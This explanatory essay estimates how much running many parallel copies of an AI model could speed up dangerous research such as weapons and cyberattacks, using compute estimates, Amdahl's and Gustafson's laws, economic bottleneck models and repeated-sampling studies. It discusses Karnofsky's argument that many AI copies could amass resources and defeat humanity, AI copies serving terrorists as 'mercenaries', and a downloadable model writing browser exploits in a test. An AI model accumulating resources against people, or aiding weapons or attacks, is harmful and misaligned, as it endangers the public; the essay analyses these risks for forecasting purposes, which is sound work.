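# How much running many parallel AI instances speeds up dangerous research

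## What does it mean to run many copies of an AI on one research problem?

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough computer chips can run many copies at once and set them all to work on one problem. A small group could put thousands of copies to work on a project without hiring anyone. That is welcome if the project is a vaccine or a theorem, but if it is a weapon, it matters a great deal how much time the extra copies would save. Expectations range from very little to nearly all of the time the work would otherwise take.

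Dangerous research means work towards cyberattacks or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also includes research on AI itself, because a better model would strengthen all of that work, even though building one is not an attack.

### Instances, agents and tokens

An *instance*, or copy, is one running session of a model. It reads and writes in *tokens*, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. An *agent* is an instance that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor and checking the result of each step before choosing the next. *Test-time compute* is the computing power a model uses while working on a task, as opposed to the computing power used to train it. A user can increase it by letting one instance work longer or by starting more instances.

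Educating a virologist or a cryptographer takes more than two decades, and educating a second one takes just as long because nobody can copy the first one's knowledge into another person. An AI model's expensive training happens only once. Each additional copy needs only chips to run on, and it starts with the same knowledge and the same gaps as the first.

Computing power therefore sets the number of copies. If a cluster of chips produces 10 million tokens a second and each instance writes 50 tokens a second, then 10,000,000 ÷ 50 = 200,000 instances can run at once. The operator cannot give all 10 million tokens a second to a single instance, because a model works out each token from the ones before it. Past a certain point, adding chips lets the operator run more instances but does not speed up each one.

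The division is only a rough guide to real hardware, because an agent deep in a long task uses far more memory than a chatbot answering a short question. A benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this by replaying recorded sessions of coding agents and counting how many a system can serve at an acceptable speed per megawatt of electricity.

### How many copies could run today

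Outsiders mostly have to estimate, because they cannot see what goes on inside AI companies. Anthropic conceded this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) and proposed that the public should be able to track, among other things, how these companies divide their computing power.

In October 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated how many human workers OpenAI's models could match. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* begins by estimating the models' token output in two ways, from reported chip numbers and from ChatGPT's traffic. Combining the two estimates gave about 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 220 million a second, which is equivalent to 4.4 million instances each producing 50 tokens a second. Epoch AI then converted the tokens into human workers, counting only tasks that the model could already do, and arrived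 at 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how many tokens equal a day of human work. An older method, which divides the company's computing power by a guess at the brain's, gives only about 100,000 workers. Earlier estimates of the number of copies are just as rough. *Counting AGIs*, a review of such estimates, quotes one of 300,000 parallel copies of GPT-4, each producing ten words a second.

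Worldwide, the numbers are larger. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses shipments of the memory that AI chips need to project the number of chips made from 2025 through 2027, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can serve. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents at once, all running the most capable models. Since agents do not sleep or take weekends, that equals the working hours of roughly 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that needs less compute, Li and Bye estimated that the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

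No single company has all of that hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. A company with a tenth of the chips in Li and Bye's projection could run roughly 3 to 17 million top-tier agents if it used the chips for nothing else. But training and experiments took more than half of OpenAI's chips in the 2025 estimate, and paying customers want the rest. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. One research project would therefore get only some of a company's chips. The 200,000 instances in the example would be a little under a twentieth of OpenAI's 4.4 million, which is a large but believable commitment.

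All these figures date quickly. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as much over that year as raw computing power did. The labs are also using more of that capacity for their own work. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson is referring to use by OpenAI's own researchers, measured by what it would cost at public prices.

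It matters a great deal who is running the copies. A leading lab owns its model and controls the chips to run it on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates from OpenAI's disclosed electrical capacity that the company has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing power. A state can build or requisition data centres, but some states start with far more computing power than others. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. A state without a leading lab also has to find a good enough model to run.

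A criminal group has to pay by the token or use a model whose weights (the file of numbers) anyone can download. At $10 per million tokens written, the price that Epoch AI used for OpenAI's GPT-5, an instance writing 50 tokens a second costs $1.80 an hour. Running a thousand instances for a day costs about $43,000, and running 200,000 costs $8.6 million. These figures leave out the charge for text that the model reads, which can be large for agents. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, so a year later the same thousand instances might cost little more than $3,000 a day. Money is therefore a weak barrier to running a thousand copies, but still a serious one to running a few hundred thousand.

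The paying group also leaves a record of its activity, and the provider can cut it off. A group that downloads a model instead avoids the provider but still needs chips, and downloadable models tend to lag behind the best closed ones. They can still be dangerous. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the downloadable model GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

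### What "faster" can mean

Using extra copies to make research faster can mean finishing a single project sooner. The *speed-up* is the calendar time the project takes without the extra copies, divided by the time it takes with them. A project that shrinks from twelve months to three has a speed-up of four.

*Throughput* is the number of separate tasks or projects finished per month. If 200,000 instances each check a different program for flaws, throughput is 200,000 times that of one instance, but each check takes just as long. Large numbers in forecasts are often throughput figures, which readers can easily mistake for speed-ups.

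Running many copies can also extend *reach*, the hardest problem that the copies can solve. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a one in a thousand chance of success. A single instance will almost certainly fail, but a thousand independent attempts have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The extra copies can therefore produce a result that would otherwise not exist. This depends on the attempts being independent and on somebody being able to pick out the one that worked.

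For a gang that extorts money from many companies, throughput matters most. A government estimating how much warning it would have of a rival's weapon needs to know the speed-up. For a small group with no weapons expert, the main worry is reach, since it makes little sense to ask how many months the group would save on a project it could never have finished on its own.

Running more copies of an AI also differs from running faster or smarter copies. The usual names for these distinctions come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom held that any one of them could eventually develop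 the technology to create the other two, which may be true over decades but is little help to someone who needs results sooner.

If a proof takes forty steps and each step needs the result of the one before, a copy that thinks ten times faster finishes in a tenth of the time. Ten copies at the ordinary speed may finish no sooner than one, because they have only one step to work on at a time. A cleverer copy might find a proof that takes five steps.

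Running more instances of the same model adds only the collective kind of advantage, though today's instances are already fast. Epoch AI estimates that humans think at around 380 words a minute, or about eight tokens a second. An instance writing 50 tokens a second is therefore about six times as fast, if a token of its text represents as much thinking as a token of human thought. Forecasts tend to combine number and speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI development, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Multiplying the two gives the thinking time of 50 million people, but a million very fast minds would not take the same time to finish a project as 50 million ordinary ones.

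### The claims that raised the question

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) argues that AI could be dangerous without being any smarter than people, because so many copies could run at once. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running a copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for one year, which is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also increase their number by earning money to rent more chips and by finding ways to run more copies on each chip.

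The arithmetic is correct if one accepts the inputs, which Karnofsky took from a report on AI timelines and presented as a simplification. Estimating what that many copies would achieve is harder, and he did not claim to have done so. He wrote that it was "hard to say" how quickly such a population could develop new technologies, though he thought it quite possible that it would quickly amass huge resources.

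*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues from growth rates that AI should bring a century of technological progress in under a decade, including new weapons of mass destruction. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Overall research effort should therefore rise sharply once the AI total rivals the human one. The paper expects the acceleration to be strongest in mathematics and computer science and weaker wherever experiments are slow or expensive. Much weapons work depends on such experiments, so it should speed up less.

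The best-known phrase in the debate is "country of geniuses in a datacenter", from Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used it to describe powerful AI that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He wrote that the chips used to train it could run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or all together. This description combines all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, so it cannot be used to isolate the effect of the number of copies.

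That essay was mostly about benefits. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei considered the dangers. He asked readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027 and taking ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. If they simply followed instructions, they would be a country of mercenaries, and he worried that terrorists might use some of them to cause destruction on a far greater scale.

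Yet Amodei rejected both the idea that such a country would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. He listed several things that would limit its speed. Experiments on cells and animals can only run so fast. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where clever theorists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a vastly greater intelligence could predict them only slightly further ahead. People and their laws slow things down, and no amount of intelligence can break the laws of physics. He expected intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by inventing an experiment in a dish to replace one on live animals.

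His own estimate for biology was that great enabling discoveries, such as gene editing, could come ten or more times as often if there were many more talented, creative researchers. Part of his evidence is that a tiny number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. This suggests that cleverer researchers would help, but it gives little reason to expect much from more researchers of the same ability. He also thought that many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so researchers could work on them in parallel. That would produce more discoveries in a decade, but it would not necessarily make any particular one come sooner.

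One of the listed limits slows dangerous research less than it slows medicine, because a group building a weapon will not wait for a regulator to approve a clinical trial, although it may lose time to secrecy. The other limits apply equally to both. Amodei put the speed of the outside world first among them. He pointed out that experiments often have to be done in sequence because each builds on the last, so a major project may have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot reduce.

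## How far do steps that must wait for each other limit the gain?

Computer designers faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when some hoped to build faster machines by connecting many processors. Amdahl (1967) argued that the gain would be small. About 40% of the instructions a computer executed were housekeeping, such as moving data to where the next calculation needed it. Amdahl thought a specially designed machine might halve that share but would be very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. The housekeeping apparently had to happen in order, so extra processors could not share it. However many were added, the computer would be at most about five to seven times as fast.

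### Amdahl's law

The 1967 paper contains no equations, but the argument is easy to turn into one. Suppose a single copy of an AI would finish a project in one unit of time. A share s of that time goes on *serial steps*, which cannot start until an earlier step has finished. The rest, 1 − s, is work that any number of copies can divide among themselves. With N copies, the serial steps still take s and the divisible work takes (1 − s)/N. The speed-up is therefore:

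speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s, which it can never exceed.

Suppose one copy would need 100 weeks to finish a project, and 20 of those weeks go to steps that must be done one after another. The project then takes at least 20 weeks, however many copies work on it. Ten copies can do the other 80 weeks of work in 8, so they finish in 28 weeks, a speed-up of 3.6. A hundred copies need 20.8 weeks, and a thousand need 20.08, a speed-up of just under 5, so the last 900 copies save about five days.

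Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the copies divide the work perfectly and lose no time to coordination. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing one memory would do only about 1.8 times the work of one, since each would sometimes wait for the other.

### Thinking and waiting

Some serial steps are thinking, such as working out what a result means before deciding what to try next. Others are waiting for something physical, such as a part to arrive or a cell culture to grow. Suppose the 20 serial weeks are half thinking and half waiting, and the 80 divisible weeks are all thinking. A single copy that thinks ten times faster would cut the thinking from 90 weeks to 9, but the 10 weeks of waiting would remain.

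| Copies at work | Serial thinking (weeks) | Waiting (weeks) | Divisible work (weeks) | Total (weeks) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at ordinary speed | 10 | 10 | 80 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 at ordinary speed | 10 | 10 | 0.08 | 20.1 | 5.0 |
| 1 at ten times the speed | 1 | 10 | 8 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 at ten times the speed | 1 | 10 | 0.008 | 11.0 | 9.1 |

A single fast copy finishes sooner than any number of ordinary ones, because only speed shortens thinking that must be done in sequence. Neither speed nor extra copies shorten the waiting, however. The thousand fast copies spend ten of their eleven weeks waiting, so making them even faster could save at most one more week.

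Planners draw a project as a network of steps, each linked to the steps that must come before it, because real projects rarely divide into one serial block and one divisible block. The *critical path* is the chain of dependent steps that takes the most time, and the project can't finish any faster than that. Suppose a team building an instrument needs six weeks to write the control software, ten weeks to get a part from a supplier, and then four weeks to test the two together. The team can write the software while it waits for the part, so the critical path is the wait plus the testing, or 14 weeks. Even if a thousand AI copies wrote the software in an afternoon, the instrument would still take 14 weeks.

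If the supplier then cuts delivery to three weeks, the critical path moves to the software, and the project takes ten weeks. The thousand copies can now shorten it to about seven. The value of extra copies therefore depends on what else is holding the project up, which can change from one month to the next. Similarly, if someone tries to delay a weapon by obstructing a step that has weeks to spare, the project slips only after those weeks are used up.

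### Taking on a bigger problem

Two decades after Amdahl, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops US nuclear weapons, ran three programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The programs simulated stress in a beam, waves on a surface and an unstable fluid. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was serial, so Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of only about 110 to 200, but Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021.

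The engineers had not broken the law. They had enlarged the problems to fit the machine, and compared its running time with the time one processor would have needed for the same enlarged problem. Gustafson observed that people with a more powerful computer seldom use it to finish the old calculation sooner. They run a finer simulation in about the same time as before. The extra detail adds mostly divisible work, while the serial part (loading the program, for example) hardly grows. If s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, the *scaled speed-up* is:

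scaled speed-up = s′ + (1 − s′) × N

This speedup rises linearly with N, the number of copies, and has no ceiling. If the team with the 100-week project still spends 100 weeks, 20 of them on serial work, but uses a thousand copies, it can do 20 weeks of serial work and 80,000 copy-weeks of divisible work. One copy would need 80,020 weeks to do the same work, about 800 times as long. But a team that only wants the original project still has to wait at least 20 weeks for it.

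Gustafson thought that engineers should always measure speed-up by scaling the problem to the number of processors. That makes sense for simulations, where more detail is nearly always welcome, but less sense for a government that wants one particular weapon before a rival has it. Someone looking for flaws in any software that might contain them is closer to Gustafson's case, because extra copies can search more software in the same time. They can also find flaws that one copy never could, if some flaws take that much searching.

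### When AI can do only some of the work

Both formulas assume that the copies can do every kind of work the project needs. Research combines many kinds, and AI may be superb at some and useless at others. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models the rate of progress as a type of average over all the tasks in a research field:

rate of progress ∝ (average of rᶿ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

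Here r is the output of each task, and θ (theta) sets the strength of the bottlenecks. When θ is 1, the formula gives an ordinary average, so a huge output on one task makes up for a small output on another. When θ is −1, as in Amdahl's law, it gives the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest outputs. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and one becomes a million times more productive. The ordinary average rises to about 500,000, but the harmonic mean rises only to just under 2.

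The effect of AI then depends on the strength of the bottlenecks, the share of tasks that machines can do, and how productive they are at those tasks. Jones does not count copies separately, but an unlimited supply of free ones would have the same effect as infinite productivity at the tasks AI can do. With θ at −1, the most that progress can accelerate is:

largest possible acceleration = 1 / (ρ × (1 − k))²

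In this formula, k is the share of research spending that already goes on machines and other non-labour inputs, about a third, and ρ (rho) is the fraction of today's human tasks that people still have to do. If AI takes over none of those tasks but every existing machine task becomes infinitely productive, research goes 2.25 times as fast. Even that is too optimistic, because much of the non-labour spending is on things like telescopes, centrifuges and buildings. If AI can do only half of the non-human part, research goes 1.44 times as fast.

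Taking over human tasks makes a much larger difference. If AI does a quarter of them, research can accelerate at most 4-fold, and if it does 90%, at most 225-fold. A tenfold acceleration is impossible until AI does about half. It would require machines to become roughly a hundred times as productive if AI does 60% of the tasks, and about ten times as productive if it does 80%. So Jones concludes that if more than half of the human research tasks in a field with bottlenecks this strong cannot be done on a computer, Amodei's country of geniuses would not accelerate that field tenfold.

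The square in the formula makes these limits higher than Amdahl's. If a third of the work becomes instantaneous, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. Jones assumes that the laboratory also moves the money it saves to the remaining tasks, which gives them 1.5 times the resources and raises the speed-up to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. This second gain applies if more staff could share the remaining tasks. If those tasks consist of waiting for something to grow, extra money will not help and the speed-up stays at 1.5.

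It is harder to establish how strong the bottlenecks are. Jones cites his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found θ below zero in every field and close to −1 in the median field, but they estimated it from differences between the people on research teams, so it is indirect evidence about machines. Jones's other evidence is the history of computing. Inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not sped up by anything like that much. He expects much larger gains from very capable AI in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is cognitive, than in drug development or particle physics.

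### Weak links in a whole economy

Charles Jones, another economist, and Christopher Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They call the slow tasks *weak links*. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the gain from making some tasks infinitely productive is:

gain in output = (1 / (1 − k))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here k is those tasks' share of the economy, and σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and the formula is Amdahl's limit again. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so at that value infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes the gain less than 1%. Infinite productivity across all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by 50% if σ is one half and by less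 than 20% if σ is 0.3.

Jones and Tonetti's account of the past supports the same conclusion. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost, even with machines improving as fast as they did. The estimate is shaky because they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks had been automated and when. When they halve its automation rate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

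They simulate two futures. If automation continues at its historical pace, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some of the essential tasks. Weak links can therefore hold growth back for decades and then stop mattering once machines take over the last of them.

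A single project can reach that point long before the economy does. An economy needs nurses and electricians, but someone developing a cyberattack may need neither. The small percentages for whole economies are therefore a poor guide to dangerous research, where what matters is the share of the project's own tasks that AI can do.

### Can people rearrange the serial steps?

One objection is that s is not fixed for a given project. It depends on how people chose to do the work when labour was scarce and slow. Amdahl acknowledged that designers of single processors had overcome one bottleneck after another, although it was hard to foresee how they would overcome the next.

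Simulation can reduce the share of steps that must wait for each other. A team that can calculate how a material behaves does not have to wait for a test, and AI instances can divide the calculations. This works only as far as the simulation is accurate, and checking that usually takes at least a few real tests.

Another way to save time is to start later steps before the earlier ones have finished. Suppose a project has ten steps in a row, and the yes or no answer to each determines the next. One copy can work on the first step while two work on the second, one for each possible answer, four on the third, and so on. With 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 copies, all ten steps can run at once and the project takes a tenth of the time, though the team throws away 1,013 of the results. Extra copies can therefore sometimes shorten serial thought, but the number needed rises steeply with each added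 step. If each step has ten possible outcomes, 1,111 copies are enough for only four steps. In much research nobody can list the possible outcomes beforehand, and when a step involves equipment, each guess needs its own equipment too.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the AI 2027 project, is the most detailed attempt to estimate what reorganisation could achieve. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI company with a "superhuman coder", an AI as good as the company's best programmer but far faster and cheap enough to run in large numbers. They assume that writing code becomes about 100 times faster. Research as a whole speeds up much less, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next.

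Kokotajlo and Lifland then list ways the company could work differently. At present, giving the best team all the company's computing power instead of a fifth might make that team only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would stand idle while people wrote code. If code could be written instantly, the team might go five times as fast. Researchers could also run smaller experiments, catch bugs before wasting a run, stop a failing run early and test more variables at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess how much each change would speed up the work, lower the result because the AI copies may share blind spots, and settle on an overall speed-up of about 5.

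The forecasters also estimate the effects of faster researchers and more researchers separately. If every researcher at the company worked 30 times faster, progress would be about 7 times as fast, because each hour of thought would have only a thirtieth of the computing power for experiments. Having 30 times as many researchers as well would multiply that by about 3, with a range from 1.5 to 6. The comparison favours speed partly because the calculation adds the extra researchers after the speedup, when computing power is already scarce. The evidence for both estimates is thin. The 7 relies largely on an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose answers the forecasters adjusted, and the 3 came from brainstorming what the extra workers could usefully do.

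Reorganising work at this scale requires dedicated tools. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that today's tools limit how much research effort a project can use effectively, though better tools may raise that limit.

### The dispute over AI 2027

The forecast starts with a speed-up of 5, which rises to 25, 250 and finally 2,000 as AI becomes more capable. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that speed-ups this large are possible only if almost every detail of the work speeds up. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI gives little help with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so the whole can go at most 100 times as fast. The critic added that in practice Amdahl's law often starts to matter at speed-ups as small as two.

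Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated this objection, arguing that an AI could get past the apparent limit by choosing better experiments. In their example, the AI is brilliant at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out, which takes up half of researchers' time. If each experiment it chooses teaches three times as much, the company learns more than twice as fast, which is the most that Amdahl's law seems to allow, without running any experiment more quickly. This is a good answer to anyone who treats today's list of tasks as fixed. However, the gain comes from better judgement, and more copies of an AI with ordinary judgement would not provide much of it. Kokotajlo and Lifland do expect some benefit from having many copies examine each experiment's design.

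In the comments, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a different reply, that the forecast's later stages assume an AI at least as good as the best human researchers at whatever would otherwise be the bottleneck. Such an AI leaves no tasks at human speed. If it does the critic's last ten activities 30 times faster, the limit of 100 becomes 3,000, even if extra copies don't help with them. Greenblatt thought a serious objection would have to be about something outside the AI, above all the computing power for experiments.

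The critic largely accepted this. *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* withdraws the claim that the law would limit progress once AI had reached each stage. But if an AI must be good at everything to count as a superhuman researcher, building one may take longer than the forecast allows. The critic still doubted that a company could go hundreds of times faster with roughly the same chips, data and human experts, and noted that nobody had published a complete list of the activities involved in making a new model.

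The forecasters later moved closer to the critic's view of the period before full automation. Their revised model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than before, in significant part because they now expect smaller speed-ups from AI that can do only some of the work.

Whether much larger speed-ups are possible is still disputed. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to imagine an AI company with the same total computing power as today's but fewer researchers and much less time for them to think. They argue that anyone who expects that company to make far less progress should expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make far more. But a bottleneck can make slowing research down matter more than speeding it up. If progress depends equally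 on thinking and on a fixed supply of computing power, with θ at −1, slowing the thinking a hundredfold cuts progress about fiftyfold, while speeding it up a hundredfold does not quite double progress.

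## Do copies of one model find different things?

The calculations so far assumed that a thousand copies get through the divisible part of a project a thousand times as fast. That is reasonable if each copy has its own piece of work, such as a different file to search for software flaws, but less so if all the copies face the same question. Because they have the same training, they may all propose the same experiment, in which case the extra copies add nothing.

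### Many tries at one problem

Copies are most useful when each attempt is a fresh roll of the dice. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs that start from the same question usually take different paths. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 1% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. A single copy that started again after every failure would need 100 attempts on average, while 500 copies working in parallel would nearly always succeed in the time one attempt takes, which is a speedup of close to a hundredfold.

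But 500 attempts at those odds produce about five right answers and 495 wrong ones. If a computer can test each answer in a second, it finds a right one within minutes. If each test takes a chemist a week, the first success comes after more than eighty weeks on average. Large numbers of attempts therefore help only when a computer can quickly tell whether a proposed result works. This is not always possible, even in mathematics. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* describes eleven independent attempts by one model to calculate a large whole number. One was correct, and without the known answer a user would have had no quick way to tell which.

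The classic experiment is *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), in which models of the time tried mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times each. On a set of real software faults, where each model got at most 250 tries and test programs identified the fixes that worked, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with all 250. The best system then available fixed 43% in a single attempt. On mathematics problems without such a checker, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when a vote or a scoring model was used to choose the final answer, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

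More attempts also don't help if p is zero. Brown and colleagues found that the Pythia models, which they suspected had seen little code in training, solved no competition programming problems in 10,000 tries at each.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) later explained why the gains slow down. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts are added, but the average over a set of problems improves much more gradually because a small number of them have tiny success rates. Suppose half of a set has a 10% chance per attempt and the other half 0.01%. A hundred attempts solve nearly all of the first half and about 1% of the second. The researchers could use the spread of success rates to forecast the results of very large numbers of attempts with a hundredth or less of the computing power.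 Somebody with one hard problem can't do this, because there is no spread to measure. If a thousand attempts all fail, the success rate may be zero, but a rate of one in a thousand would give the same result more than a third of the time.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports diminishing returns from repeated runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. The first doubling of the number of runs added 5.4 percentage points, and the last added only 1.5. Epoch AI then ran GPT-5 100 more times on each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

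But a hundred attempts is few for a long problem. Epoch AI gives the example of a solution with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024, so it takes about 709 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. With twenty such steps, it takes about 727,000. A better model that gets each step right nine times in ten would need only about six attempts at the twenty-step problem. Checking each step before starting the next would help even more. Ten copies of the original model could each try a step, pass on a version that works, and complete all twenty steps 98% of the time, while 727,000 attempts without such checks would succeed only half the time.

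The checker can also be wrong. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that a later version of FrontierMath corrected 135 problems and removed 12, after which every model scored higher. Some problems that GPT-5 seemed unable to solve may therefore have had a faulty answer key, in which case correct answers would have been marked wrong however many copies were run.

### The effective number of copies

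Even if each run is random, all the copies have the same p on a given problem. If it is beyond one of them, it is beyond them all. Pollsters have a similar difficulty, because interviewing ten members of one household tells them less than interviewing ten strangers. They correct for it with a formula that gives the *effective number of copies* when applied to AI:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

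Here N is the number of copies running and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of any two, which is 0 if their results are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With 1,000 copies and a correlation of 0.1, the formula gives 1,000 / (1 + 99.9), or about 10. Adding more copies hardly helps, even up to a million, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 in this case.

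A thousand such copies are still more likely to make a discovery than 10 independent ones. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula is exact for averages, such as an estimate of how often a model succeeds. The chance of at least one success follows a different rule. Suppose the average success rate is 1%, and problems vary in difficulty enough to produce a correlation of 0.1. If that variation follows a beta distribution, a standard assumption, Bay and Yearick's equations give 1,000 copies about a 35% chance of solving a randomly chosen problem. Ten independent copies would have just under a 10% chance, and 1,000 independent ones would be almost certain to succeed. Even 100,000 correlated copies would reach only about 57%, because many of the problems are nearly impossible for all of them.

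Without a checker, the copies need another way to choose an answer, and voting works poorly. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by a very small model at each of 500 mathematics problems. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%. Voting had stopped improving by about the 64th attempt, because when the most common answer is wrong, extra votes only increase its lead.

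Letting the copies talk to each other can make them even more alike. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested teams of up to thirty agents. The Ringelmann effect is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, who found that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard as the group grows. Most of the agents ran on openly available models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, agents saw each other's answers before revising. In one comparison condition they saw their own earlier answers instead, and in the other they saw answers to unrelated questions.

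On a hard four-choice test, thirty debating agents produced only as much variety of answers as 1.12 independent ones. On 30% of the questions, all thirty gave the same wrong answer. The agents already agreed almost completely before they saw each other's answers, so debate was not the main cause. Debate reduced variety more on arithmetic problems with open answers. There, thirty debating agents produced as much variety as 1.8 independent ones, compared with about six for thirty agents that only reconsidered their own answers. But much of the lost variety was in wrong answers, and the two kinds of team were about equally accurate.

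Mixing three families of models was the only change in these tests that raised the limit for debating teams. On the four-choice test, a mixed team of thirty counted as 1.34 agents instead of 1.12, and the estimated limit for a team of any size rose from about 1.2 to 1.9. Bertalanič and Fortuna's abstract describes this as escaping the ceiling, but their detailed results still show a limit.

These numbers probably exaggerate how alike research agents would be. A four-choice question leaves little room to differ, and agents that all choose the right answer count as lacking variety. The agents had no tools, no separate roles and no way to test an answer. A research agent makes hundreds of choices and sees the results of its experiments, so small early differences can lead copies to take different paths. The shared blind spots are harder to dismiss, because they persisted as the models improved.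 Copies of the 32-billion-parameter model agreed with each other more than copies of the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family did. Five debating copies of a model that reasons at length before answering counted as 1.02.

### How alike are different models?

A team of models from different companies could avoid much of this if the models had different blind spots, but their errors tend to overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

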